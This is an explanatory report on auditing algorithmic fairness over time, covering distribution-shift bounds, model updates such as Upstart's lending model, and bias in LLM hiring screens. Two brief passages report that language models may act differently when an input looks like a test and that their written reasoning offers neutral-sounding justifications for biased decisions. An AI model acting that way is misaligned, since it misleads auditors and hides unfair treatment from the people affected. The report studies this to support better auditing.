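The gap reaches 26 points only if the people who become more common in group A are all people the model approves, and those who become more common in group B are all people it rejects. The model would then approve 60% of group A and 34% of group B. But a shift of the same size could leave the gap at six points, if the kinds of people who became more common were as likely to be approved as the kinds who became less common.

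For this lender, the bound guarantees an impact ratio of 0.8 only if V is below about 0.002. This means that the frequencies of the various kinds of applicant change by only about 4.5%, which few lenders could promise.

The advertising campaign described earlier shows why the general formula can overestimate the change. The campaign cut the share of group B's repayers with long credit histories from a half to a fifth, and the group's true positive rate fell by six points. The same three steps, applied to repayers alone with β = 0.8 and V = 0.36, allow a fall of 24 points. The third step is too pessimistic here because it allows for a model that approves everyone of some kinds and nobody of others. This model approved 90% of repayers with long histories and 70% of those with short ones. Using the actual standard deviation of those approval rates, 0.1, gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, the true change.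 An auditor who knows which feature will shift, and the approval rate for each value of it, can therefore estimate the change much more closely than the general formula does.

Chen and colleagues also apply the bound to applicants who respond to the model by improving their scores. They assume that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that people just below the threshold try to cross it, succeeding more often the closer they are. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and only one group's members within 0.1 below it try to cross. Half succeed, so the group's selection rate rises by five points. The general bound allows a change of about 13 points. The paper's formula for this case omits the square root and allows only 1.7 points, less than the real change, so an auditor should use the general bound.

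### How the bounds did on census data

Chen and colleagues tested both bounds on 1,599,229 records from a US Census Bureau survey covering 2014 to 2018. They trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from ten features, including age, occupation and education, and compared selection rates for women and men at many thresholds. In one test, they applied a model trained on a state's 2014 records to the same state in 2018. In another, they applied one state's model to a different state in the same year.

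Real populations rarely undergo pure label shift or pure covariate shift, so the team used a statistical test to see which was the closer match. Over time, the income outcome had a shift score of 0.1, and every feature scored below 0.01. Between states, income scored only about 0.0001, while race, sex, weekly hours and class of worker scored from about 0.03 to 0.26.

They therefore used the label-shift bound for the four-year gap. It overestimated the growth in disparity, as an upper bound should, but was of the same order of magnitude, so it could still be several times too high. For moves between states, the covariate-shift bound on demographic parity was useful only at some thresholds. A separate bound for equal opportunity worked better. It finds the highest and lowest true positive rates each group could have and takes the combination with the largest gap between groups. This bound was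 tightest for the more accurate models.

Pay growth is one possible reason for the overestimate over time. If the $50,000 threshold was not adjusted for inflation, rising wages would have moved people above it while their jobs and education stayed the same. That is concept shift, and it would not have changed the model's selections.

The test was also easier than a forecast because the 2018 records show how far base rates had moved since 2014. An auditor working in 2014 would have had to guess the size of that change.

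### Replaying past years

An auditor who distrusts formulas can rerun the model on old applications. For the impact ratio, the lender would run version 1 on every application from 2018 to 2025 and compute the ratio for each year. This requires the archived files and each applicant's group, but no repayment records. Checking equalized odds the same way would also require knowing who repaid, which the lender never learned for the people it rejected.

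If version 1 was trained on data from those same years, it may perform better on them than on new data. The census test avoids this by training on 2014 data and testing on 2018 data. The lender could do the same by using version 1's training method on its older data and testing the resulting model on later applications, but the result would apply to the method rather than to version 1.

There are also few past years to examine. If the ratio stayed above 0.8 in all eight, the chance of failure could still be as high as 31% a year at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the years were independent. Those years may also not include a serious downturn.

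The outcome of a replay can depend on how the auditor counts people. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* replayed employment predictions over ten yearly rounds of census data in 29 states, comparing the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people under a model updated at fixed intervals and under a frozen copy. Updating narrowed the average gap by 0.69 percentage points when each record counted once, but widened it by 0.53 points when the same predictions were weighted by the number of people each record represented. Black people's false positive rate was higher under updating in both cases, so the narrower gap did not come from fewer false positives for them.

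A lender faces the same choice when it decides whether to count applications or applicants, because some people apply several times. It should settle this before the replay, for the same reason it fixes the margin in advance.

### Inventing a bad year

The auditor can also use old records to simulate a year that has not happened. To imitate the visible downturn, the auditor takes 1,000 group B records and keeps all 600 non-repayers but only a random 200 of the 400 repayers. Repayers now make up 25% of the remaining 800. The model approves 160 repayers and 120 non-repayers, or 35% of the 800.

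To simulate the downturn that does not show in the files, the auditor keeps all 1,000 records and relabels a random 150 of the 400 repayers as defaulters. The model still approves 440 people, but its false positive rate rises to 32%. The auditor should run both simulations because they violate different fairness criteria.

Asiaee and Aryan used the resampling approach on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census income records, with three invented pairs of base rates:

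| Base rates in the two groups | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 0.149 |
| 15% and 40% | 0.189 |
| 8% and 45% | 0.216 |

The gap grew as the base rates moved apart, as the formula predicts, but it was already 0.149 when they differed by only five percentage points. If both groups had the same error rates, that difference could produce a gap of at most 0.05, so most of the gap must have come from unequal error rates. An auditor who forecast only the base rates would have missed that part of the gap.

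Resampling by outcome doesn't change the distribution of features among repayers or among non-repayers, so equalized odds can fail in such a test only by chance. Asiaee and Aryan's experiments confirm that their formulas are right when label shift occurs, but they aren't evidence that real populations change in that way.

### Estimating the disparity before outcomes arrive

Once 2027 begins, the lender will have new applications long before it has new repayment records. It can count approvals immediately, so it doesn't need to estimate the impact ratio. Estimates are useful for quantities that depend on who will repay.

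If the true and false positive rates have not changed, the selection rate reveals the base rate:

base rate = (selection rate − false positive rate)/(true positive rate − false positive rate).

When approvals in group B fall to 35%, the formula gives (0.35 − 0.20)/0.60, or 25%. The auditor can then estimate that only 57% of group B's approved borrowers will repay, and so forecast a failure of predictive parity months before the defaults occur. Asiaee and Aryan show that, under label shift, an auditor can recover a model's overall error rate in the same way.

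They also tested a method that uses each applicant's predicted probability instead of the yes-or-no decision. It starts with a guess at the new base rate, adjusts everyone's probability to fit, takes the average as the next guess and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They recommend this method when the model was originally well calibrated. In their tests, both methods worked about equally well with at least 500 new applicants per group. Both require data on each applicant's group, which many companies do not record.

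Even with 500 applicants, the 95% confidence interval around the 25% estimate runs from about 18% to 32%, before allowing for any error in the audited true and false positive rates.

A more serious weakness is that the assumption of unchanged error rates determines the answer. The lender's earlier examples show what happens when it is false:

| What happened in group B | Approved | Estimated base rate | True base rate |
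|---|---|---|---|
| Downturn that shows in the files | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| Downturn that does not show | 44% | 40% | 25% |
| More repayers become self-employed | 40% | 33% | 40% |

In the hidden downturn, the estimate shows no problem even though defaults rise and equalized odds fails. In the shift to self-employment, it suggests that fewer people can repay, when in fact the model is wrongly rejecting more of those who can. No amount of unlabelled data would correct either mistake. The auditor could compare the estimate with outside evidence, such as local unemployment. If estimated repayment collapsed while unemployment held steady, the auditor would have reason to doubt the assumption.

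Knowing the outcomes for a few records helps a great deal. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, combine a small set of records that have known outcomes with a large set that doesn't, and fill in the missing outcomes. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) took a similar approach, and in tests on several datasets, adding records without known outcomes significantly reduced estimation error.

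The lender's past records show that about 73% of group B's approved applicants repay. Suppose a trial showed that 14% of the group's rejected applicants would also have repaid. If 1,000 new applicants from group B applied and the lender approved 440 of them, the auditor would expect about 320 of those approved and 80 of the 560 rejected to be people who would repay a loan. The lender would then have approved about 320 of the 400 applicants who would repay, a true positive rate of 80%.

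Those percentages must still apply to the new applicants, and in the hidden downturn they would not. In that case, 45% of approved borrowers would repay. The outcomes of 100 new loans would be enough to show that something had gone wrong, because a sample of that size is accurate to about ten percentage points, but the auditor would have to wait for those outcomes.

### Training a model for a stated shift

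A developer can train a model to stay fair over a range of conditions, instead of asking how an existing one would behave. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* that methods for limiting the chance of an unfair model typically assume that the training data represent the people the model will be used on. They wanted guarantees that would still hold under *demographic shift*, in which some categories of people become more common but the mix of people within each category stays the same.

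If the categories are the lender's groups A and B, this shift is harmless, because none of the lender's criteria depends on the groups' relative sizes. The guarantee matters when the mix of some other category, such as occupation, changes within a group. The lender might require that the two groups' true positive rates differ by at most five percentage points whenever self-employed people make up between a third and two-thirds of group B's repayers. Its present model meets that requirement only when their share is no more than half, so the developer would have to find a better one.

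Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define fairness as stability when the composition of protected groups changes. The lender approves 50% of group A and 44% of group B, so every ten-point rise in group B's share of applicants lowers the overall approval rate by 0.6 points. The overall rate's sensitivity to the mix equals the demographic parity gap, which is six points here. The paper's guarantees hold across a range of compositions, so the developer does not need to know which one the model will encounter.

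Ehyaei and colleagues allow for more kinds of change. They certify the worst disparity over every population within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the audited sample. This distance measures how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, by Cherian and Candès, uses repeated resampling of the audit data to bound disparities in many groups at once, and extends this to certain distribution shifts. Both methods also account for sampling error, which an auditor using the formulas of Chen and colleagues has to allow for separately.

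Someone has to choose the range or the distance in each of these methods. A developer who chooses a small one gets a guarantee more easily, but the guarantee covers less.

### When an outside audit carries over

An outside auditor may not have data on the right population. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, consider a company that answers an auditor's test queries but won't reveal who its customers are, so the auditor has to find plausible profiles elsewhere. They trained an income model on census data from California, where the rates at which it predicted high incomes for women and men differed by 0.01. When they audited the model with data from each of the other states, the estimated gap was off by 0.13 on average. An auditor using data from any of six states, including Nebraska and Utah, would have reached the wrong conclusion about the model.

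They also prove that the error can grow in proportion to the distance between the two populations, measured as the share of people you would have to replace to turn one population into the other. The error can grow faster for a small group. If group B makes up a fifth of applicants, replacing 5% of all applicants could mean replacing a quarter of group B.

Their remedy is for the company to give the auditor a dataset based on its own records, with noise added or with synthetic people in place of real ones to protect privacy. If the company prepares the data honestly, the auditor gets the right population for today, but the dataset will go out of date like any other audit sample.

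A larger audit does not solve the problem. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a way to audit generative AI systems with generated test cases, notes that running more of its tests reduces uncertainty only about the population of test cases. The auditor needs a separate argument connecting the test cases to real users, and a type of situation missing from the tests cannot affect the result. Jafta and colleagues would likewise require auditors to justify borrowing a threshold from another population.

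Sampling from live decisions makes such an argument unnecessary, at least for the period sampled. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes that the auditor pick a random set of upcoming cases and publish a sealed record of the choice before the first one arrives. Neither side can then change the sample, and the system cannot detect which cases are in it, so the sample's failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the true rate. Separate test cases lack this protection. If a system detected half of them and failed 80% less often on those, the audit would measure only 60% of the true failure rate.

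*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Liu, Cao and Shen, 2026) studies when a third party's conclusion can be trusted. Under label shift, if group A has not changed, a pass from a third-party audit carries over to the lender's real applicants as long as group B's base rate among them is at least a third.

### Has the forecast only moved?

A sceptic could reply that none of this is forecasting, because the bounds require the size of the shift, the certificates a distance, and the training methods a range. An auditor can't use any of them without first estimating how the population will change, which is the hard part of forecasting. An auditor could also choose the input that gives the desired result. For example, the lender is safe with V at 0.002, but with V at 0.04 the bound permits an impact ratio of 0.57.

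The mathematics does not supply the size of the shift, and Chen and colleagues assume a limit on it. But the auditor can now replace "Will the model stay fair?", which gives a critic little to check, with a question people can investigate, such as "Will at least a third of group B's applicants be able to repay?" The lender has default records, economists have forecasts, and a local official may know that a large employer is about to close. Someone who thinks the base rate could fall to 30% has a specific reason to reject the auditor's prediction. An auditor who assumes an implausibly small shift has to do so publicly, and anyone can compare the figure with the largest change in the past ten years.

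This reply works better for label shift than for covariate shift. A base rate is one number per group that most people can understand, but V summarizes the whole mix of applicants, and few people would know whether 0.04 is a lot. V is also hard to estimate from files with dozens of features. If the new population includes a kind of applicant that the audit lacked, V has no finite value and the bound is useless. The lender could calculate V from a few broad features, such as occupation and length of credit history, and assume that little else will change, but critics could dispute that assumption as well.

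Even the base rate is only partly observable, since the lender doesn't know how many rejected applicants would have repaid. The one-third figure is right only if the trouble shows up in the applicants' files, so a critic should question the kind of shift before its size. A real recession would probably mix both kinds, and the auditor cannot simply add the two bounds together, because Chen and colleagues say that this would require extra information about the populations in between. Invented years are more practical for mixtures, because the auditor can remove some repayers and relabel others in the same test.

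Deho and colleagues found that the size of a shift was a poor guide to the disparity that followed. This is compatible with a bound, which limits how large the disparity can become but doesn't predict its actual size. A small enough shift is therefore reassuring, but a large one is only a reason to measure the disparity again, since it may not have grown.

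## When the model, its settings or its prompt changes

Suppose the vendor releases version 2 of the credit model in April 2027 and the lender switches to it. The auditor's prediction covered only version 1. It might still hold for version 2, but the auditor needs a reason to think so. An update that improves overall accuracy can leave the gap between groups as wide as before, as recalibration did in some of the surgical models.

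### An audit overtaken by an update

Upstart, a US company, sells banks software that assesses applicants for personal and car loans. Its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. Upstart's model considers unusual data, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that applicants from historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions paid more than otherwise similar people. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 the company, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, agreed to let a law firm test the model independently and publish its findings.

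The third of the firm's four public reports, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), investigated further when an impact ratio was statistically significant and below 0.90, a stricter limit than four-fifths. The ratio for Black applicants' approvals fell below that limit in the first and third quarters of 2021 and again in the first quarter of 2022. Hispanic applicants had a favourable ratio in early 2021 and an unfavourable one a year later, though it stayed above 0.90. (Upstart supplied the 2022 figures, while the firm calculated the earlier ones.) The firm found no sign that any single variable was standing in for race, and it stressed that a low ratio does not by itself prove a legal violation. Upstart called the disparity "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says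 it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

Under US lending law, a lender whose model disadvantages a protected group may have to replace it with a less discriminatory one that would meet its business needs as well. The firm looked for such a model by retraining Upstart's with many combinations of the existing variables and training settings, and recorded the accuracy and disparity of each version. One version would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants and would probably have been good enough to use. But Upstart updated its model before the firm had finished. Because the search had been done on a retired model, the firm recommended that Upstart repeat it on the current model and on later ones.

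The third report appeared 21 months after the monitorship began. If a company updates its model faster than an outsider can audit it, every finding will be about a past version. Upstart responded by strengthening its own tests for disparities before each update. This solves the timing problem but leaves outsiders relying on the company's results.

### How accurate a fairer model has to be

The monitorship ended without agreement on how to tell whether a fairer model is accurate enough. Upstart scores its models by their error in predicting default and early repayment, so a lower score is better. It splits past loans into parts, trains the model on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. The scores vary from part to part because some are harder to predict than others.

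Relman Colfax calculated from five parts that Upstart's average score had a standard error of 10 points, so it would accept an alternative model whose average was within 10 points of the current model's. Upstart instead compares the two models part by part, over at least 15 tests, and checks whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero.

Invented scores show how the two methods can disagree:

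| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 470 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 530 | 500 |
| Fairer model | 475 | 495 | 505 | 515 | 535 | 505 |

The law firm would accept the fairer model because the current model's average has a standard error of 10, but Upstart would reject the fairer model because it is worse on every part.

Upstart has the better statistical argument about whether a difference exists. Both models are tested on the same loans, so when one part of the data is hard to predict, both models' errors rise. The spread between parts is therefore little help in judging which model is better. The law firm argues that a real difference can be too small to matter. In an experiment, it trained two models on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points worse than the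 other model's. On loans from early 2019, the gap was 0.4 points, and the fairer model did better on two of the five parts. The experiment was not a true forecast, because the firm had used data up to 2021 to decide which variables to drop from the fairer model.

Upstart argued that Relman Colfax's rule would sacrifice too much accuracy, to which the lenders and investors who fund its loans are highly sensitive. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the firm accepted that a court might side with Upstart. But it replied that developers optimize the existing model for the chosen accuracy measure, so a fairer model will usually score a little worse. A company that insists on equal accuracy will therefore rarely adopt a fairer model, and its testing risks becoming "window-dressing".

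Both rules depend too much on the amount of data. With 15 parts instead of five, the law firm's allowance would shrink from 10 points to about 5, although a lost point of accuracy would cost Upstart as much as before. Under Upstart's comparison, a fairer model would be rejected over a trivial loss if there were enough data. A margin fixed in advance avoids both problems. Some lenders already have one. For example, they may accept a 5% deterioration in an accuracy measure between development and later data, and apply the same limit to fairer alternatives. Upstart has a margin too, since it usually wants a gain of at least one point before it makes an update. The parties would still have had to agree on how large a loss was tolerable, but they could have argued about that in dollars.

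### Testing both versions on the same people

If the lender audits version 1 in 2026 and version 2 in 2027 and finds a larger gap, the cause could be the new version or the new applicants. To separate the two effects, the lender can keep an unchanged copy of version 1 and run both versions on the same 2027 applications.

Testing both versions on the same applicants also reduces sampling error. Suppose that among 1,000 applicants from group B, version 1 approves 440 and version 2 approves 410. Version 2 rejects 50 people whom version 1 approves, and approves 20 whom version 1 rejects. Everyone else gets the same answer from both, so only those 70 people contribute to the difference. The approval rate drops by three percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 4.6. If the lender had tested each version on a separate sample of 1,000, the interval would have run from a drop of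 7.3 points to a rise of 1.3, and the lender couldn't have told whether version 2 was worse for the group. If group A's approval rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.82, which still passes.

The lender can compare selection rates this way on the day version 2 arrives. To compare error rates again, it also needs repayment records, which it doesn't have for people whom only version 2 would approve.

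Ceross and Zhu, in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, study how far an auditor can trust such a comparison over several periods. In each period they take the size of the gap between groups under the updated model and subtract the size of the gap under the frozen one. Then they average over the T periods:

D = (1/T) × Σ (|updated gap| − |frozen gap|).

They calculate D separately for true and false positive rates. A negative D means that updating made the gaps smaller on average than they would have been without it.

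Using absolute values biases the estimate of D, because chance makes small gaps look larger, as it does in a single audit. Suppose the frozen model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of five points, so D is 5. With 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the frozen model will appear to have a gap of 2 points on average, so the estimate of D will average about 3. Adding more periods of the same size makes the auditor more confident in this estimate without correcting it, since each period has the same bias.

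Testing both models on the same people doesn't always reduce the uncertainty about D either. In one pair of simulations, the link between the two models' predictions roughly halved the variance of the estimate when both gaps favoured the same group, but increased it by half when they favoured opposite groups.

### More conclusions, more of them wrong

The researchers then simulated 2,000 audits, 100 for each of 20 update histories, with 1,250 people in each of ten periods. They set a margin of 0.5 percentage points and classified each audit by its 95% interval for D. An interval entirely below −0.5 counted as a reduction, one entirely above +0.5 as an increase, and one entirely between those limits as no change larger than the margin. Any other result was inconclusive.

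They compared two ways of computing the interval. Both use the *bootstrap*, which draws thousands of new samples from the audit's records to see how much the estimate varies. The *percentile* interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. The *basic* interval has the same width but is flipped around the audit's estimate. If the percentile interval extends one point below the estimate and three above, the basic interval extends three below and one above.

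| True positive rates, 2,000 audits | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Incorrect conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 |
| Share of conclusions that were wrong | 3.7% | 10.3% |

Switching from the percentile interval to the basic interval produced nearly five times as many correct conclusions and 14 times as many incorrect ones on the same data. In 13 of the 43 errors, the audit declared a reduction that had not occurred. In one of these audits, updating had widened the average gap by 2.1 points, but the audit estimated that it had narrowed by 1.9 points. The basic interval barely supported declaring a reduction, while the percentile interval left the result inconclusive.

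An auditor under pressure to deliver a finding will be tempted to use the basic interval. The percentile interval was not very useful either, since it left 96% of the audits undecided. Data on 1,250 people per period was often too little to settle a question about half a percentage point. These figures come from one selected setting. Across the wider set of simulations, the basic interval usually contained the true change less often than the percentile interval, but sometimes more often, so neither method is always safer.

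The lender should therefore choose both the margin and the interval method before it sees any results, and accept "inconclusive" as an answer. It should also report each group's rates under both versions, because a gap can close without either group being better off, as the calibration gap did in the surgical pneumonia model. Suppose that after the shift to contract work, version 1 approves 80% of group A's repayers and 70% of group B's, while version 2 approves 73% and 69%. The gap has shrunk from ten points to four, so the lender meets its five-point limit again, but version 2 refuses a larger share of creditworthy people in both groups.

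### Updates that must preserve the disparity

An owner might be allowed to change the model as long as the disparity stays the same. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) work out what an auditor would need to check that condition for demographic parity. The auditor receives a sample of the current model's decisions and a description of the models the owner may switch to, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The auditor doesn't need to know the current model's type. In a *weak* audit, the auditor estimates the current disparity and finds one permitted model with nearly the same disparity. In a *strong* audit, the auditor finds every such model, so the owner can choose among them.

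Earlier work by Yan and Zhang, which Ajarra and Basu cite, was stricter and required the new model to give the same answers as the old one on a chosen set of records. Those records constrained the model so tightly that the owner could hardly change it. The owner can change much more if only the gap has to stay the same.

The number of records the auditor needs depends on how flexible the permitted models are. The standard measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of people for whom the models could produce every possible combination of yes and no. For models that separate people with a straight line on a two-feature chart, it is three, because a line can split three suitably placed people in all eight ways. Approving one member of a group instead of another doesn't change the group's selection rate, so an auditor checking parity can treat the two decisions as equivalent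 and needs less detail.

The *SP dimension* (for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations left after merging those that discriminate in the same way. In Ajarra and Basu's straight-line example, with two people from one group and one from the other, the eight combinations reduce to five, so the dimension is about 2.3 instead of 3.

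The number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension and to 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will tolerate, so halving ε takes about four times as many records. Uneven groups also require more records. Under the formula, a sample with a fifth of its records from group B must be about 56% larger than an evenly split one.

For a finite list of N permitted models and a probability δ of failure, the formula is

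(18/ε²) × ln(8N/δ).

With a tolerance of five points, a 5% chance of failure and 100 permitted models, the auditor needs about 70,000 records. Permitting 1,000 models raises that only to about 86,000, so the auditor can give the owner far more choice with relatively few extra records. These figures are for worst-case guarantees. In tests with 1,000 records, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and by 0.8 on student records. But if the permitted models are so flexible that their VC dimension is infinite, no number of records is enough. An owner who wants this kind of approval has to say in advance roughly what the next model will be.

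A new version can preserve one fairness criterion and break another. If version 2 approved 50% of group A and 44% of group B by lottery, it would keep the lender's six-point parity gap. But its true positive rates would also differ by six points, which exceeds the five-point limit for equalized odds, and it would refuse about half of the lender's good customers. The visible downturn that cuts version 1's impact ratio to 0.70 would leave the lottery's at 0.88, so two models with the same disparity today may need different forecasts.

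### Prompts and documents as settings

A language model generates text in response to text. An employer can use one to screen job applicants by sending it a *prompt* that contains instructions, a job description and a CV, and asks for a yes or a no. The prompt and any documents inserted into it are settings, like the threshold in the lender's model. A recruiter can rewrite them in a minute and may not think of this as changing the software.

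*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested how much such settings matter. The researchers gave real information technology CVs to models from several companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and changed only the names to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt like those in earlier studies, the models showed little bias.

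The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from Meta's or General Motors' careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The size of the bias varied unpredictably with the combination of details.

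An employer could pass an audit with the simple prompt, then add a paragraph about its values and be running a system that nobody had tested. The same could happen if a manager responded to a hiring freeze by telling the tool to be more selective. The prompts included an instruction not to discriminate throughout, so an auditor can't rely on that instruction to keep the result steady. Each published figure averages four wordings of the instruction, so a single wording could do better or worse than the average.

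Models remained biased when the researchers replaced candidates' names with membership of a college's alumni group. They treated candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, differently from those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this, because it contained neutral-sounding justifications for biased decisions.

Editing the models' internal workings was more reliable. When a model processes a CV, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found the direction in those numbers that separated one race or gender from the other, and moved every candidate to the midpoint between the two. Across all the prompts they tried, the remaining bias was usually under one percentage point and always under 2.5. Scores on a standard knowledge test fell by under 0.5% for two of the models and by between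 1% and 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. An auditor could make more confident forecasts about a system that stays fair when its prompt changes. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

### When the supplier changes the model

Replacing the model can reverse the direction of a disparity. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same task and prompt. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real US job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans.

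GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, advanced candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.01 points. An employer that upgraded from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have seen the gap change to 0.61 points in favour of Black-sounding names, and then disappear to within detectable limits with GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

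The apparent reversal between generations is based on a single model from 2023. Whether there is a general trend hardly matters to an auditor, because the later models also differ from one another. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black candidates, while its larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had no gap that the test could detect.

The name also affected decisions more often than the averages suggest. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. It favoured the Black-sounding name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White-sounding name in about 1,460, so most of the effect cancelled out in the average. A new version could keep the same three-point average gap but reject different people.

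A supplier can also change what a model does without changing the model's name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models play a venture capital investor. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed in name and university. Testing one model on one pitch took 5,400 requests, 25 for each of 216 profiles. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and tried to repeat the exercise a year later.

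The suppliers had retired two of the four models, and the service Facchini had used to reach a third no longer offered it. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available in the same way. The date in its name indicates a fixed version, but when Facchini sent the model exactly the same prompts again, the pattern of bias had changed significantly. The extra money it gave to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, compared with those from less prestigious universities, had fallen by about a fifth.

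This preference was present in every model, old and new, although its size varied. In one successor it affected whether founders got money but not how much. Facchini concludes that the bias is common to language models as a class and tends to persist, while measurements of it go out of date. An auditor could therefore be fairly confident about the direction of this preference in the next model, but much less confident that it would stay within a numerical limit. Gao and colleagues found that the direction did change for race and gender, so even this limited confidence should not be extended to them.

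Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data, and doesn't claim that favouring elite universities is unfair. For three of the four suppliers, the old and new models were tested a year apart, so other changes in that year could have contributed to any differences between their results. The 2025 records for the surviving model don't include the version name that OpenAI's server returned. The collection code shows which model Facchini requested, but there is no independent confirmation of which one answered.

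Suppliers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents they can edit at any time. In both cases Facchini could check, the supplier gave less notice than promised. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and on 8 October began answering requests for it with gemini-3.8-flash, so a two-month audit begun at release would have finished after the model was replaced.

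### Keeping control of changes

The lender needs a record of what produced each decision. For its credit model, this includes the version, the approval threshold and the date. For a system built on a language model, it also includes the full prompt with any inserted documents, the model name requested, the name the server returned, and settings such as *temperature*, which controls how much the answers vary at random. Facchini could rule out the prompt as the cause of the change because the files from both years were byte-for-byte identical.

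Version records show only the changes that somebody labels. The lender can detect other changes by keeping a frozen set of past applications, with each applicant's group recorded, and rerunning it regularly. The inputs never change, so a different result must come from the system. If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, a single altered decision proves that something has changed. A language model's answers may vary at random, so the lender should run the set several times at the start to learn how much variation is normal. Language models may also behave differently when an input is recognisable as a test.

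Such a set needn't be huge. Suppose an update alters 5% of decisions in group B, some in each direction, and the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change in the group's selection rate. It needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05/0.02² ≈ 980

applications from that group. With separate samples before and after the update, it would need nearly 10,000 each time. If no decision changes among 1,000 records, the lender can be 95% confident that the update alters fewer than about 0.3% of decisions on similar applications. That is weaker than proof that the two versions are the same, which *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* would accept only from the model's own records.

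A frozen set slowly stops resembling the people who apply, so the lender should also run both versions on recent applications before a planned update. A reasonable scheme would be:

| Change | What the lender should do |
|---|---|
| Screen layout, or other code that cannot affect a decision | Record it |
| Approval threshold | Recalculate selection rates from stored scores, and re-estimate error rates |
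| Retraining with the same variables | Compare both versions on recent applications; commission a new audit if the disparity changes by more than the margin or the result is inconclusive |
| New variables, or a different type of model | Commission a new audit |
| Prompt wording or inserted documents | Rerun the frozen set with the complete live prompt, then proceed as for retraining |
| Supplier replaces the model | Commission a new audit before switching, if there is time |
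| Frozen set gives different results with no announced change | Treat it as a new version and ask the supplier what happened |

Small changes can add up. If the lender compares each update only with the one before and allows a margin of five points, four updates that each widen the gap by two points will all pass, and the gap will end up eight points wider. The lender should instead compare each new version with the last one that had a full audit.

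Someone must also be able to hold back an update until the tests are finished. The CFPB tried to arrange this with Upstart. In November 2020 it issued a letter promising not to act against the company under fair-lending law over its underwriting algorithm. In return, Upstart had to report significant changes to its model before making them, test it periodically for disparities and accuracy by group, and submit the results.

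In April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a large number of variables to its model. The CFPB asked for more time to review them. Upstart then asked to shorten the term of its no-action letter so that it could react promptly to market changes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). The CFPB ended the letter that June, so Upstart no longer had to wait for a review. The letter had given the CFPB early warning of the update, but the CFPB couldn't delay it for longer than Upstart was willing to wait. A lender that buys its model from a vendor could ask for stronger rights in the contract, such as the right to keep using version 1 until it has finished testing version 2.

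## Monitoring the system after deployment

Once version 1 starts handling applications in January 2027, the lender can check the auditor's forecast before December by running a *monitor*, a program that updates an estimate of the disparity after each decision and warns someone when the estimate passes a limit. Updating the estimate takes simple arithmetic, but choosing a rule for the warning is harder because a monitor checks the data far more often than an auditor does.

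### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

The obvious rule is to repeat the audit's significance test on each month's applications. If the model treats the groups equally and the twelve monthly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46.

With weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%. The lender could instead test all the data collected so far each time. Successive tests would then use mostly the same data, which lowers the chance to about 20% for twelve tests, but it keeps rising with each further test.

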